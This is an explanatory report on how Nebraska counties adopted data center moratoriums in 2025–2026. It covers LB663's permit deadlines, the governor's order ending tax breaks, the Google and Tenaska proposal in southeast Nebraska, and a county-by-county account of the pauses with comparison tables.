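LB663 began as a farm bill, which the Nebraska Farm Bureau supported as a way to give livestock producers enforceable timelines when they apply for county permits. But Baird Holm's *Nebraska Legislature Streamlines County Conditional Use Permitting* (2026), an analysis by an Omaha law firm that represents developers, points out that the new deadlines aren't limited to livestock, although other parts of the same statute expressly are. The county officials' association has publicly agreed that the law covers every conditional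 use permit. The law took effect on 18 July 2026, according to Baird Holm's *Nebraska Statute Streamlining County Conditional Use Permits Takes Effect* (2026).

Where the county board makes the final decision, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 663* (2026) sets this timetable:

1. The county has 30 days after an application arrives to decide whether it is complete. If something is missing, the county has 10 more days to tell the developer what, and then 30 days to check the developer's reply.
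2. The planning commission must make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving a complete application.
3. The county board then makes its own check for completeness, with the same 30-day and 10-day limits.
4. The board must grant or deny the permit within 90 days of receiving what it considers a complete application. If it does neither, the developer gets the permit automatically.

If a developer files a complete application on 1 August 2026, the county has about six to eight months to decide. The board's deadline is late January 2027 if both bodies count their 90 days from the day they receive the application, or late March if both first use the full 30 days to check it for completeness and count from then.

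The automatic permit applies only when the board is late. The law sets no consequence if the planning commission misses its 90-day deadline, and the board's clock doesn't start until the commission makes a recommendation. A commission could in theory hold up a project by never voting. The developer would then probably have to ask a court to order a vote, and a delay that looked deliberate would help the developer's case.

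LB663 also makes permits harder to refuse. Officials must presume that an applicant will obey local, state and federal rules, and approve the application unless they have factual evidence against it. They must also put their findings in writing. A hydrologist's report that a project would break a county water standard might be enough to justify a refusal, but a resident's general fear about water probably wouldn't be. If the county has no water standard, even a good report gives officials weaker grounds to refuse.

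In return, county decisions are now harder to overturn. Anyone who appeals one needs "clear and convincing" evidence that it was arbitrary, illegal or contrary to the county's zoning rules. This standard protects a well-documented denial as much as an approval.

### Jon Cannon's prediction

Jon Cannon, who directs the Nebraska Association of County Officials, expected the law to cause more delays, though its supporters wanted to stop counties from delaying projects needlessly. A county with outdated rules now has only months to judge a complicated application, and if it misses the deadline, the permit is granted automatically. Cannon told Flatwater Free Press that counties would probably update their regulations first, and that they "may put moratoriums on a lot of things, not just data centers."

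His argument depends on whether a moratorium pauses the deadline for deciding an application. LB663 does not provide for moratoriums. According to the sponsor's summary in the Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent* (2025), the process pauses while the county waits for missing information from the applicant. The final law also lets a board ask for more time if it learns something that "materially affects" an application. The board can then require a new application or hold a hearing at least 90 days later, and it then has another 90 days to decide.

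A board might try to use that exception by treating its new moratorium as information that affects the application. That argument would be weak, since the exception seems meant for facts about the project. The exception also refers to the planning commission's 90-day period when it almost certainly means the board's, so a developer could argue that it has usually expired by the time the board gets the case. Even if the exception applied, the board would face another deadline, again with an automatic permit if it didn't act.

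The six-to-eight-month timetable probably still applies to applications that arrived before the moratorium. Because a 12-month pause is longer than that, a board that set an application aside until the moratorium ended could approve the project by accident.

An application that arrives during the moratorium is harder to decide. The county would argue that it never received the application because its rules prevented staff from accepting it. The developer would reply that the clock starts on "receipt", that a county resolution can't suspend a state law, and that the permit became automatic when the board failed to vote. Lawyers on both sides would probably find support in the law's text.

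A county's safest course is to deny such an application in writing, by the deadline, stating that its zoning rules currently prohibit the use. That works only if the moratorium is a valid zoning rule, which is another reason to send the moratorium through the planning commission. A county whose zoning rules don't list data centers can also deny the application on that ground, because state law allows conditional use permits only for uses those rules specifically identify. LB663's deadlines don't apply to rezonings, so they don't prevent a county from pausing those.

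Cannon was therefore right about the incentive, although a moratorium helps a county most if it is in place before anyone applies. At least 12 Nebraska counties had one by 20 July, according to *Pillen rescinds ImagiNE Act tax incentives for new Nebraska data centers* (Bamer, 2026). It is less clear how many acted because of LB663. Residents of Gage County worried that LB663 and LB1261 together would rush the process, but they were also reacting to Tenaska's land options nearby. Counties in Iowa, where LB663 doesn't apply, adopted pauses in the same months. The law probably made moratoriums more attractive to Nebraska boards that already had reasons to want them.

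### Pillen's order on tax breaks

On 20 July, two days after LB663 took effect, Pillen signed Executive Order 26-17. It stops the state from approving new data center applications under the ImagiNE Nebraska Act, the state's main business incentive program. Pillen first said the order would apply to large data centers, then clarified that it covered all new ones.

Jacobson said the program refunds all of a qualifying company's sales taxes and its personal property taxes on equipment, while local governments keep the taxes on land and buildings. A company that invests more than $50 million doesn't have to create any jobs to qualify. These terms suit data centers particularly well because they have a lot of expensive equipment and few employees for their size. Pillen didn't know how much data centers had received under the program but called it "too much".

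In April, Conrad had proposed a similar measure, an amendment to LB1261 that would have denied state tax incentives to the private power plants but not to the data centers they served. Jacobson voted against it but later, according to Pillen, gave the governor the idea for the order. Jacobson told Bamer that senators had been moving quickly at the end of the session and that "the heat has turned up" since then. Lynne Walz, the Democrat running against Pillen, accused him of lobbying for the same incentives less than four months earlier.

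Pillen said the order was "not a moratorium" in the Nebraska Governor's Office's *Gov. Pillen Signs Executive Order on Data Centers*. In the National Taxpayers Union's *Nebraska Executive Order Against Data Centers Makes State Tax Policy Worse*, the president of an anti-tax group called it an "effective moratorium" because data center builders would lose a benefit open to other businesses. The comparison with a county moratorium is weak, because a developer in Woodbury County can't file an application at all, while a developer in Nebraska can still apply in any county that accepts applications and build without the refund. Some companies may choose another state because of the order, but Jacobson doubts that they need the money.

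The order also requires three state agencies to review data center proposals together and decide whether each is in the state's interest. Pillen said any local entity that pursues a data center must now follow the order's guidelines. His office's announcement describes no state permit or penalty that would enforce this against a county, and a governor can't rewrite the zoning statutes by executive order. He wrote in his August column that he still believed in letting communities make their own decisions. A county can therefore approve a data center, reject one or impose a moratorium, as it could before 20 July.

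### The task force and the 2027 session

The order also created a task force, and Pillen appointed its 17 members in August. They include the heads of the state's three largest public utilities, the chief executive of Tenaska, two managers of natural resources districts and a building trades leader, according to the Nebraska Governor's Office's *Gov. Pillen Announces Appointments to the Newly Created Data Center Task Force*. The task force's job was to study how data centers affect water, the grid and local infrastructure, and to make sure county officials had the zoning guidance they needed.

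Only two of the group's members were county commissioners, from Lincoln and Sarpy counties, and neither county was among the 11 with a moratorium in early July. Sarpy already has five data centers. The utilities and Tenaska, which had supported LB1261, had several representatives, while the Farmers Union and the Sierra Club, which had opposed it, had none. The members knew a great deal about electricity, but residents of Otoe or Gage County could reasonably doubt that the group shared their concerns.

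The task force adopted a resolution with findings and recommendations for the Legislature at its last meeting, on 19 November (Kleiber, 2026, *Nebraska's data center task force sends recommendations to Legislature*). The resolution made four recommendations (Adams, 2026, *Pillen announces Data Center Task Force final findings, recommendations*), but the governor's announcement didn't give their content (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nebraska Data Center Task Force Adopts Resolution With Four Policy Recommendations*). The recommendations don't bind counties or the Legislature.

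Jacobson plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would write the tax order into law, so that a later governor couldn't withdraw it. He says the bill would keep local control. Pillen wants to go further and impose additional taxes on data centers. The session opens in January, and Otoe County's pause can last until May, so the Legislature may change the tax terms while the county is still writing its rules.

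## Southeast Nebraska and the Google and Tenaska proposal

Otoe County and its neighbors in southeast Nebraska spent much of 2026 arguing about an unannounced data center. In March, Flatwater Free Press' *Google proposes Nebraska data center requiring more power than all of Lincoln* revealed that Google was considering a data center that could need more than three times as much electricity as Lincoln, the state capital, uses at its summer peak. The plans did not specify a site but named Tenaska as the power supplier, and Tenaska had been buying options on farmland in Gage, Lancaster, Cass and Otoe counties. By mid-September, Gage, Cass and Otoe had adopted moratoriums, and Lancaster had considered one but chosen a task force instead.

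### What the documents show

Documents that circulated at a private meeting of a Nebraska public power district in January 2026 outline a data center of 1,000 to 3,000 MW that could open as soon as 2029, and a private gas plant to power it. Flatwater Free Press got the documents by promising not to identify its source, and reported on them with Grist, an environmental news organization.

Lincoln's utility needs about 800 MW on the hottest days, so the comparison with Lincoln holds only near the top of the range. At the bottom, 1,000 MW, the data center would need about a quarter more power than the city. LB1261 protects a customer's power plant only if the customer's load exceeds that same 1,000 MW. Kenneth Gillingham, an energy economist at Yale, said the center would be one of the largest in the country.

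The gas plant could produce more than twice as much power as the state's largest existing plant, the 1,365 MW Gerald Gentleman Station. The companies planned to capture carbon dioxide from the new plant on a larger scale than any American gas plant does now. Tallgrass Energy, a pipeline company, might supply the gas and carry the carbon dioxide away.

Google and Tenaska didn't respond to the reporters. Tallgrass said it had no partnership for a new data center or a Tenaska gas plant in Nebraska, which doesn't contradict the documents because they described its role only as a possibility. The Omaha Public Power District said it knew of a potential project that LB1261 could affect but wouldn't say more. Kenny Zoeller, who directs policy research for Governor Pillen, came closest to confirming the plan when he acknowledged that the companies had taken part in discussions that led to LB1261.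 He said the governor's office hadn't drafted the bill for any one project.

Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* lists the Nebraska project as "unconfirmed by Google". The plan was serious enough to reach a utility, but nothing public shows that Google had decided to build it.

Google already has data centers in Papillion, Omaha and Lincoln. The Lincoln one, near Interstate 80 and North 56th Street, is easy to confuse with the new proposal, partly because it also began in secrecy. People knew it for years only as "Agate", until Google announced it in 2023. It is now running, and Epoch AI's *Google Lincoln* (2026) estimates that its computers can draw 141 MW, rising to 283 MW in late 2027. Even the smallest version of the new center would need about seven times the current figure. (The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI's estimate leaves out cooling.)

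### Tenaska's land options

Tenaska began signing options in December 2025, using the names of two limited liability companies. Flatwater Free Press added up the acreage from county deed records, first in March and again in May:

| County | Acres under option by 11 March 2026 | Acres under option in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gage | At least 1,000 | At least 1,509 |
| Lancaster | At least 450 | Nearly 680 |
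| Cass | At least 860 | At least 1,123 |
| Otoe | Nearly 300 | At least 1,454 |
| Total | About 2,600 | About 4,770 |

The May total is about seven and a half square miles. Otoe's share grew almost fivefold in ten weeks, and the county started to debate a moratorium over the same period. In late August, Weissert and Bryan put Tenaska's potential options in Cass County at more than 1,300 acres, along Highway 75 south of Murray and Beaver Lake. They didn't separate signed options from those Tenaska was still seeking.

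An option lets Tenaska buy the land by a certain date but doesn't require it to, so these totals are probably much larger than any one project. The Cass County land is about 40 miles from the part of Gage County that interested Tenaska. LB1261 protects a power plant only if it is on or next to its customer's site, so one plant couldn't serve both places. Tenaska was probably comparing sites or planning more than one project.

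The company's representatives gave people slightly different accounts of what the land was for. Rick Wheatley, who owns about 80 acres in Otoe County, said a representative told him in the fall of 2025 that Tenaska wanted 2,000 acres near a gas pipeline for a power plant, possibly to supply an AI center. Wheatley said the representative then "backpedaled" and called it a business park. Wheatley wondered who would build a business park "in the middle of nowhere" and turned the offer down.

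Emily Haxby and two other members of the Gage County board met a Tenaska representative early in 2026. She heard about a gas plant in the northeast of the county that would serve an industrial park, which could hold factories, a data center or both. She understood that the company wanted 1,000 to 3,000 acres. She worried about whether Tenaska would talk to the public, since that part of the county is growing quickly, and whether the area had enough natural resources for the industry that might come.

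State Senator Myron Dorn, whose district includes Gage County, signed an option on about 80 acres of his land. According to Flatwater Free Press' *Nebraska lawmaker among those who optioned land for potential data center project*, he said Tenaska's representatives talked about data centers, a power plant and a pipeline, but never told him outright that his land would hold a data center with its own gas plant. He disclosed the deal as a potential conflict of interest only after a reporter called, on the day the Legislature began debating LB1261. He chose not to abstain, writing that his was "only one of 49" votes and that the bill would benefit the whole state.

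Residents concluded from this that Google's data center might be coming to their county. Their guess was reasonable, because the documents named Tenaska, which was looking for a large block of land near a pipeline at about the same time. But no public record connects a particular field to Google. Tenaska's chief executive, Chris Leitner, told lawmakers that the company works with customers across the country who are looking at Nebraska, so some or all of the land could be for somebody else. In August a Tenaska spokesperson told Weissert and Bryan only that the company was exploring whether it could build power plants for large users, "whether that is a data center or other form of economic development."

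Developers have a reason to keep quiet, since a farmer who knows that Google is the buyer will ask for more money. Utilities say nondisclosure agreements can also cover these talks. But the secrecy seems to have made the opposition worse in southeast Nebraska. Jon Cannon of the county officials' association advises developers to tell rural residents about large projects as early as possible. He told Flatwater Free Press that when people learn of one from a neighbor who has just signed a contract, they get "very excited, and not in a good way." Heather McKenzie, who works in labor relations in Lincoln and supports data centers, told Weissert and Bryan that she thinks many people dislike the projects "because it's being sprung on them."

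### Otoe County votes first

Otoe County's board voted for its pause on 19 May, according to *Otoe County passes moratorium, data center or not* (Swanson, 2026). Wynee Benedict of Nebraska City asked the board whether the county had enough water for a data center, who would pay for its power and whether it would heat the surrounding area. She cited the reporting on Google's proposal. Benedict wanted the county to have rules before a data center arrived so it wouldn't have to "play catch up."

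Jim Nemec, another resident, worried about the county's reputation. He said it had turned down a lot of things, almost as a reflex, and might need to say yes to a few. "Are we sending out the impression that business is closed here?" he asked. But he said he understood why the county might want a temporary ban to study the subject. He and Benedict could both accept a pause that ended with workable rules, but they disagreed about whether outsiders would see the ban as that kind of pause.

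The county also formed a committee to review its comprehensive plan. Benedict and her neighbors said they would research the effects of data centers and share what they found when the committee produced a draft.

### How Gage County arrived at 12 months

Gage County started earlier than Otoe but took much longer. On 1 April, about three weeks after the Google story, Gage's board held off on a moratorium and sent the question to the planning commission (Kennedy, 2026, *Gage County sends data center review to planning and zoning commission*).

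Residents began organizing before the commission acted. On a Sunday in late April, nearly 70 people met at the community center in Adams, a village of 500 in the northeast of the county, where Tenaska had told Haxby it wanted to build. The organizers shared what they had heard about the project, and people discussed how to get a countywide moratorium. Anna Wolken, who helped organize the meeting, acknowledged that they knew little. She told Flatwater Free Press they were "going with the assumption" that the project would include both a gas plant and a data center, and that both would use local water.

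By the planning commission's hearing on 16 June, the crowd was too big for the courtroom in Beatrice, the county seat, and spilled into the next room, according to Nebraska Public Media. Janice Jacobsen of Adams asked everyone who wanted a moratorium to raise a hand, and almost everyone did. Wanda Garrett of Beatrice said the developers didn't care about the county's water or its people, only about making money. In four hours, only Eli Waring, an associate developer at Tenaska, spoke against a pause. The commission unanimously recommended an 18-month moratorium.

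The county board took up the recommendation seven weeks later. In the meantime, three residents had asked the board to hold its own public hearing, according to minutes of 22 July from Gage County (2026). Another 11 people spoke at the meeting on 5 August about a hearing, the local economy and whether the county needed a moratorium. The board then voted 5–2 to adopt an eight-month moratorium, which it could extend. Haxby and Rick Clabaugh voted against it, according to the minutes in Gage County's *Board of Supervisors Meeting* (2026).

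Haxby and Clabaugh probably did not oppose a pause itself, since immediately after the vote they proposed a public hearing on the full 18 months. The board agreed 7–0. The county had a moratorium in force while it prepared to ask the public how long the moratorium should last, so no developer could apply in the meantime.

The hearing took place on 2 September. Gage County's *Agenda* (2026) moved it from the boardroom to the Hevelone Center and allowed the board to vote the same day. Dozens of people spoke, and the audience overwhelmingly favored an 18-month moratorium, according to KLKN-TV's *Gage County holds public hearing about possible moratorium on data centers*. One speaker said that even three miles from a daycare or nursing home was too close for a data center. Some said the board would do what it wanted regardless of what they said. Another asked the board to begin regaining the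 county's trust by pausing both data centers and the power plants that would serve them.

On 16 September, the Gage County board settled on a 12-month moratorium, as Sears (2026) reported in *Gage County approves 12-month data center moratorium*. The board had first approved eight months, while the planning commission and most of the speakers wanted 18. An eight-month moratorium would have expired in early April 2027, probably while the Legislature was still working on data center bills. The longer term should give the county time to see what the state does before it finishes its own rules.

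Sears describes the pause as covering permits for data centers, so it might not apply to a power plant, as the speaker on 2 September feared. This gap is probably small, because a plant large enough to qualify under LB1261 would almost certainly need a data center beside it.

### Does a pause scare off business?

Waring objected to a moratorium at the June hearing because of the "potential signal it can send to the business community". He said that even a short moratorium could suggest that a county was not interested in this kind of development, and that other counties had avoided moratoriums for that reason. Nebraska Public Media later summarized this as a warning about appearing closed for business, which is a broader claim than his because it covers business in general, not just data centers.

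Hill, a Logan County commissioner, said Waring's warning wouldn't apply there because his board had made it clear that the pause would last "just twelve months until we can get regulations fixed up for them." That is a good answer if the county writes the rules, but companies will have more reason to believe Waring if it extends the pause instead.

Waring's argument has some merit, though his employer had an interest in avoiding delay. Leitner had told lawmakers that Tenaska had reserved more than $2 billion of generating equipment that could be available in late 2028. A company in that position may prefer a county where it can apply right away, and its customers can choose among many states, so a year's delay could be enough to lose the project.

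Some evidence points the other way. In the statement that Weissert and Bryan published on 26 August, Tenaska still said it saw opportunities to work with communities and public power in Nebraska. By then Otoe's pause was three months old, and Gage and Cass had adopted theirs. But a friendly statement is easy for a company to make, and it can't show how many other developers saw the moratoriums and never made contact.

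How much the signal matters also depends on what a county wants. For the people in Beatrice who wanted no data center at all, discouraging developers was the goal. For a county that would accept one on good terms, the risk of discouraging them is probably modest, because a company planning to spend billions of dollars has to care more about power, land and the permanent rules than about a pause with an end date.

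### Cass County pauses with a draft in hand

Cass County's planning commission had already prepared data center regulations when it met in July. It recommended them to the county board but also recommended a moratorium, because its members decided they needed more time to research data centers and define the zoning rules, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Cass County moves closer to moratorium on data centers*. The commission left the moratorium's length to the board.

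On the morning of 11 August, the Cass County board held a public hearing and voted 5–0 for a 12-month moratorium. Adams reported that the board put off the draft regulations until 22 September. Because it already had a draft, Cass began its pause further along than Otoe or Gage.

Like Tenaska, the data center operator CyrusOne has land along Highway 75. It controls nearly 400 acres outside Plattsmouth, but told Weissert and Bryan that it had announced no project and built nothing on the site. That land would have given Cass County a reason to write rules even if the Google documents had never leaked.

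At a meeting in the firehouse in Murdock, a Cass County village of about 275 people, conservative farmers and the Nebraska Sierra Club were unusual allies against labor leaders who wanted the construction jobs. Judy Stroy, whose family farms just outside the village, worried about how much farmland the country loses each year. Ken Winston, the Sierra Club's attorney, accepted that data centers would "happen somewhere" but thought communities should be able to refuse them. Mike Gage, who leads the state AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, called data centers a big opportunity for some small towns, although he also worried about AI replacing workers.

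### Why Lancaster County chose a task force

Lancaster County, which includes Lincoln, came close to adopting a moratorium too. In late August its board considered a resolution that called for a 12-month moratorium and cited the effects of data centers on natural resources, utilities and neighbors' health. The board revised the text and planned to return to it two weeks later, according to Stanton. On 15 September Commissioner Matt Schulte, who had proposed the moratorium, told Adcox that it would not go ahead.

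The county's zoning explains most of the difference. Lancaster's rules don't provide for data centers, so the county would have to change them before a developer could build one. Someone had already proposed such a change, but Schulte said the county wouldn't consider it until the task force had finished. For a developer who wants to build on farmland outside Lincoln, the effect is much the same as a moratorium.

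Woodbury County, Iowa, decided that a similar gap in its zoning required a pause. Lancaster County thought the gap already gave it enough protection, which is a fairly strong position in Nebraska because LB663 doesn't rush a county into changing its zoning. But a developer might argue that a data center fits an existing zoning category, such as a warehouse. A moratorium that named data centers would have removed that argument.

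A task force also avoids the signal that Waring warned about, and Schulte seemed to want the county to look open to development. "We do think that we as a society need data centers," he said. He wanted them in the right place, using the right amount of power and water. The group's subjects include whether a large new customer would raise everyone else's electric rates, how much groundwater the drier parts of the county can spare, where the used water would go, and how big a data center should be.

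Schulte hoped that the group would include many rural residents, because they live under the county's zoning rules and most people in Lincoln don't. He called the group's schedule "very aggressive". A moratorium would guarantee residents a set number of months unless the board voted to end it early, but the wait in Lancaster lasts only as long as the task force does. If the group works quickly, the county could be ready for its first application before its three neighbors are.

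### Where the project and the counties stood in December 2026

By early December there was no sign that Google had confirmed the proposal or that Tenaska had picked a site. Otoe's pause can last until May 2027 and Cass's until August. Gage's should end in September 2027 if the county counts the 12 months from its last vote. Lancaster's has no fixed end date.

These dates make a 2029 opening difficult in the three counties with moratoriums. If Otoe's pause runs its full length, a developer could apply in late May 2027 and might wait six to eight months for a decision under LB663. Construction could then start around the beginning of 2028, which would leave at most two years to build what might be the largest power plant in Nebraska. In Cass and Gage, construction would start a few months later.

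The delay is less of a problem under LB1261, because the companies have until the end of 2031 to sign a contract with the local utility. They could also look for land inside a city or village, where the county pauses don't apply, or in a county that is still taking applications. Tenaska's land options also expire. If the counties haven't written their rules by then, the company will have to negotiate extensions with the farmers, give up the land, or exercise the options without knowing whether it can build.

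## The other Nebraska counties

Otoe was the only one of the 11 counties on the July list where Tenaska was known to hold land options. Many of the other ten may have had no proposal. Minutes of the votes in Butler, Custer, Hayes and Seward counties don't name a data center developer. They mostly show that the boards had old or missing zoning rules and wanted new ones in place before anyone applied.

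### The first pauses, in 2025

Hitchcock County, on the Kansas border in the southwest, adopted the earliest known pause in Nebraska on 3 February 2025, according to *Nebraska Moratoria* (2026), an inventory that runs to April 2026. The pause isn't on the July list. This county did have a named operator. At the 3 February meeting, the zoning administrator reported on letters with MB Computing and a cease and desist action over a data center and cryptocurrency mine south of Trenton, according to minutes from Hitchcock County (2025). The assessor told the board what the site might pay in property tax. Two weeks earlier, the county had denied another applicant's request for a data mining operation.

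Hitchcock County's moratorium could have lasted a year, but the county wrote its rules in about six weeks. The planning commission held a hearing on the zoning amendments, and a final hearing followed on 17 March. The new rules allow data centers and cryptocurrency mines by conditional use permit in two zoning districts. In October 2025 the county approved a data center for MB Club LLC. Hitchcock is the clearest Nebraska example of a moratorium that led to rules and then to a permit, although the county had an easier job than one facing a 1,000 MW project.

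The board of Hayes County, directly to the north, voted 2–0 on 28 February 2025, with one member absent, to pause data centers and cryptocurrency mining. That is the earliest known date for any of the 11. The board also paused wind and solar projects at the same meeting. The minutes from Hayes County (2025) include no reasons. On 30 June 2026 the board considered a much broader 12-month pause that also covered batteries, "AI facilities", carbon dioxide pipelines and high-voltage power lines, according to Hayes County (2026). Hayes was on the July list two days later, so the motion presumably passed.

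Red Willow County, east of Hitchcock, adopted a 12-month moratorium on 22 September 2025. The board approved it together with other items in a single vote, according to Citizen Portal's *Red Willow County adopts 12‑month zoning moratorium on data centers* (2025), a machine-written summary of the meeting.

Together with Dundy, Furnas and Harlan, these counties form an unbroken row along the Kansas border, with Hayes just north of the row. Neighbors may have been copying each other, but the dates of the Dundy, Furnas and Harlan votes aren't established. The 2025 pauses came before the Legislature passed LB663 and LB1261 and before the Google documents leaked, so neither the bills nor the leak can explain those pauses. In Hitchcock, at least, the worry began with cryptocurrency mining.

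### Butler, Custer and Seward

Butler County's moratorium came out of an argument about solar farms and poultry barns. The county, northwest of Lincoln, had no zoning. On 25 February 2026, its planning commission voted to recommend pausing wind farms, solar farms, battery storage, data processing centers and landfills while it wrote a comprehensive plan. The data center pause passed 5–2, according to Butler County (2026). A proposal to pause poultry barns as well failed 3–4, after one member said it could keep young people from returning home to farm.

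The Butler County board held its own hearing on 16 March. The minutes summarize what 15 speakers said, and none of the summaries mentions data centers. Most of the debate was about a solar farm that Sandhills Energy had been developing for seven years. Supervisor Brad Vandenberg mentioned talk of a data center in the village of Brainard but said the person behind it hadn't approached the county or township board. The county's planning consultant, Tim Keelan, said that 90% of about 800 responses to a resident survey favored a moratorium. The board adopted the moratorium 4–1.

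Tony Krafka, who voted no, asked whether any new project would even start in the next nine months and said the pause "isn't going to affect anyone." He was probably right about data centers, but not about the solar farm. Sandhills said it had already invested $15 million, placed $100 million in equipment orders it couldn't cancel, and started construction. The board nevertheless removed an exemption for projects under construction, because deciding when construction begins is hard.

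That leaves Butler's moratorium open to challenge, and a lawsuit about solar panels could end the county's pause on data centers. The board adopted the moratorium before the county had a comprehensive plan, the same flaw as in *Deans v. West*, and Sandhills may have spent enough to claim a vested right.

Custer County, in central Nebraska, took more care with procedure. Its planning commission scheduled a hearing for 25 March on a moratorium on "Tech Facilities", which Custer County (2026) defined to include data centers, cryptocurrency mining and battery storage. The same agenda included LB663, the permit deadline bill, a small sign that officials had the bill in mind. The county board held a 13-minute hearing on 31 March and unanimously approved a pause until 30 September, according to Custer County's *Minutes of the Custer Co. Board of Supervisor* (2026).

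The board and the planning commission planned to tour data centers around Clay Center, about 100 miles to the southeast, on 11 May, according to Custer County's *Public Meeting Notice* (2026). Later that month the administrator of Broken Bow, the county seat, told the board that the city was also looking to adopt data center zoning, according to Custer County. The county's pause doesn't apply inside Broken Bow, but if the two sets of rules match, a developer gains less by moving a project across the city limits.

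Seward County, just west of Lincoln, adopted a data center moratorium on 30 June. It lasts 12 months or until new rules take effect, whichever comes first. Board chair Misty Ahmic had been taking calls about water and researching data centers, and she planned to discuss a possible groundwater study with the local natural resources districts. Nobody spoke when she invited comments on the resolution. All three commissioners present voted for it (Seward County, 2026).

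The resolution is stricter than Woodbury County's in one way, because it stops construction from starting and has no exemption for a developer who already holds a permit. But its definition leaves a large loophole, because it covers only a facility that gets most of its income from compiling, storing and maintaining digital information. A company such as Google or Meta, which gets most of its revenue from advertising, could build a data center to run its own services and argue that the building doesn't meet the definition. Woodbury's definition avoids that argument because it is based on what the building does.

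Nance County copied nearly all of the resolution, including the definition, and its board unanimously adopted its version on 11 August (Nance County, 2026). One of the few changes was to add livestock to the list of those whose health a data center might affect.

### Why pause without a project?

Logan County Clerk Jennifer Nicholson gave the usual reason after her county's vote on 15 July. "Data centers are popping up everywhere," she told Nebraska Public Media, and Logan was already rewriting a comprehensive plan and zoning rules that didn't mention them. Commissioner Jon Hill said several residents liked the idea of data centers, while others worried about water and electric rates. He had read about sites of 3,000 or 5,000 acres and wanted to know why the largest data centers needed so much land.

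Many counties were in Logan's position. Of those that answered Nebraska Public Media's questions, 27 had recently updated their plans, were doing so or were about to. Some didn't name data centers as the reason but were taking them into account. A county that is already paying for a rewrite can add a moratorium at little extra expense. It gives up little if nobody was going to apply, and it avoids the legal risks of acting after an application arrives.

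Cody Fenwick, the zoning administrator in Keith County, in western Nebraska, thought it would be irresponsible not to plan for data centers. "You cannot stop a legal activity, but you can regulate it," he said. This is good planning advice, but it overstates the law. A county can stop a legal activity temporarily, as Keith County had done with commercial wind and solar projects. In July 2025 it extended its pause on those projects for 12 months or until it had a new plan and zoning rules, according to Citizen Portal's *Keith County extends 12-month moratorium on commercial wind and solar projects* (2025). Fenwick's remark better fits a permanent countywide ban, which would be harder to defend.

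### Why the counts differ

The last published statewide count is 12, from mid-July, when Logan joined the original 11. On 20 July, *Pillen ends data center tax breaks but urges Nebraskans not to 'overreact'* (Reyes, 2026) put the number at "about a dozen". Nebraska Public Media, reporting on Cass County's planning commission, wrote that Cass would be "at least the 12th".

The caution was justified, because Red Willow's 12-month moratorium was still in effect in July but the county wasn't on the list. *Nebraska Moratoria* included Red Willow but omitted Butler and Custer, which had both voted in March. Both kinds of source can miss counties, since surveys rely on replies and inventories rely on the records their compilers can find.

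Some measures are also hard to classify. Cherry County, in the north, adopted its general pause on conditional use permits in the same week as Logan's vote. The headline on Wonnenberg's report described the pause as a way to prevent a data center, but Nebraska Public Media didn't count it. If it had, Logan would have been the 13th county.

Box Butte County, in the northwest, is on the list, but it may not have a data center moratorium. Citizen Portal's *Box Butte County extends moratorium on commercial energy projects* (2026), another machine-written summary, describes a pause on commercial energy production and doesn't mention data centers. The subjects of the zoning update that the board ordered don't include data centers either. The county may have a separate data center moratorium, or Nebraska Public Media may have counted the energy one.

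With Gage, Cass and Nance added to the 12, at least 15 counties had adopted a data center moratorium by 11 August. Red Willow and Cherry would bring the total to 17. Three other counties are uncertain. Garfield County's planning commission had voted for a moratorium by mid-July, but the county board's decision isn't known. Loup County's resolution is unsigned. Clay County's board discussed a moratorium on 21 July (Clay County, 2026), but the result isn't known. Fewer moratoriums may have been in force by December, because Red Willow's and Custer's were due to end in September unless the county boards extended them.

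| County | On July list? | Adopted | Length | Recorded trigger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock | No | 3 February 2025 | One year or until new rules; replaced by rules in 2025 | Zoning didn't adequately cover data centers or cryptocurrency mining | *Nebraska Moratoria* |
| Hayes | Yes | 28 February 2025; broader pause taken up 30 June 2026 | First not stated; second 12 months | Not stated | Hayes County |
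| Red Willow | No | 22 September 2025 | 12 months | Not stated | *Nebraska Moratoria* |
| Butler | Yes | 16 March 2026 | Not stated | First county plan and zoning; resident survey | Butler County |
| Custer | Yes | 31 March 2026 | To 30 September 2026 | Not stated | Custer County |
| Otoe | Yes | 19 May 2026 | Up to a year | Reports of the Google and Tenaska plans | Flatwater Free Press |
| Seward | Yes | 30 June 2026 | 12 months or until new rules | No data center rules | Seward County |
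| Box Butte | Yes | Not established | Not established; energy pause runs to 18 March 2028 or until new rules | Not established | Citizen Portal |
| Dundy, Furnas, Harlan, Johnson, Kearney | Yes | By 2 July 2026 | Not established | Not established | Nebraska Public Media |
| Cherry (all conditional use permits) | No | By 14 July 2026 | Six months | Spread of data centers in Nebraska | Wonnenberg |
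| Logan | No | 15 July 2026 | 12 months | Zoning rewrite; no data center rules | Nebraska Public Media |
| Gage | No | 5 August 2026 | Eight months, later set at 12 | Tenaska's land options | Gage County; Sears |
| Cass | No | 11 August 2026 | 12 months | More time to research and write rules | Adams |
| Nance | No | 11 August 2026 | 12 months or until new rules | No data center rules | Nance County |

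### Counties that refuse, allow or welcome data centers

Officials in counties without data center rules gave Nebraska Public Media opposite answers about how they would handle an application. Officials in Clay and Cuming counties said they would deny any. Brown and Johnson counties would allow a data center with a special use permit, as would Holt County in the northeast. Holt's zoning administrator, Marv Fritz, said he was open to anything that would help the county develop.

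The counties disagree about what it means when a zoning code doesn't mention data centers. The state's limit on permits for unlisted uses favors Clay and Cuming's interpretation. Brown, Johnson and Holt would need to fit a data center into a broader category already in their rules, and a neighbor who opposed the project could challenge that classification. A county that welcomes data centers therefore also has a reason to write rules for them.

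Clay County's refusal isn't due to unfamiliarity, since Custer's officials began their tour in Clay Center, its county seat. Clay's board may have considered a moratorium because a formal pause is harder to dispute than a gap in the code.

Johnson County is on the list of moratoriums and also among the counties that would allow a data center by permit. Nebraska Public Media asked about both current and future rules, so Johnson would probably allow data centers by permit once its moratorium ends.

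In the ten counties without a zoning department or a planning commission, a developer building on open farmland may not need a county zoning permit. Butler County was in a similar position until March. One resident told its board that having no zoning had made the county "a magnet for outside development".

Developers were also looking beyond the southeast. The renewable energy company Geronimo had shown interest in Madison, Wayne and Pierce counties, in the northeast. None of the three counties was on the July list, and Madison had chosen permit rules instead of a moratorium.

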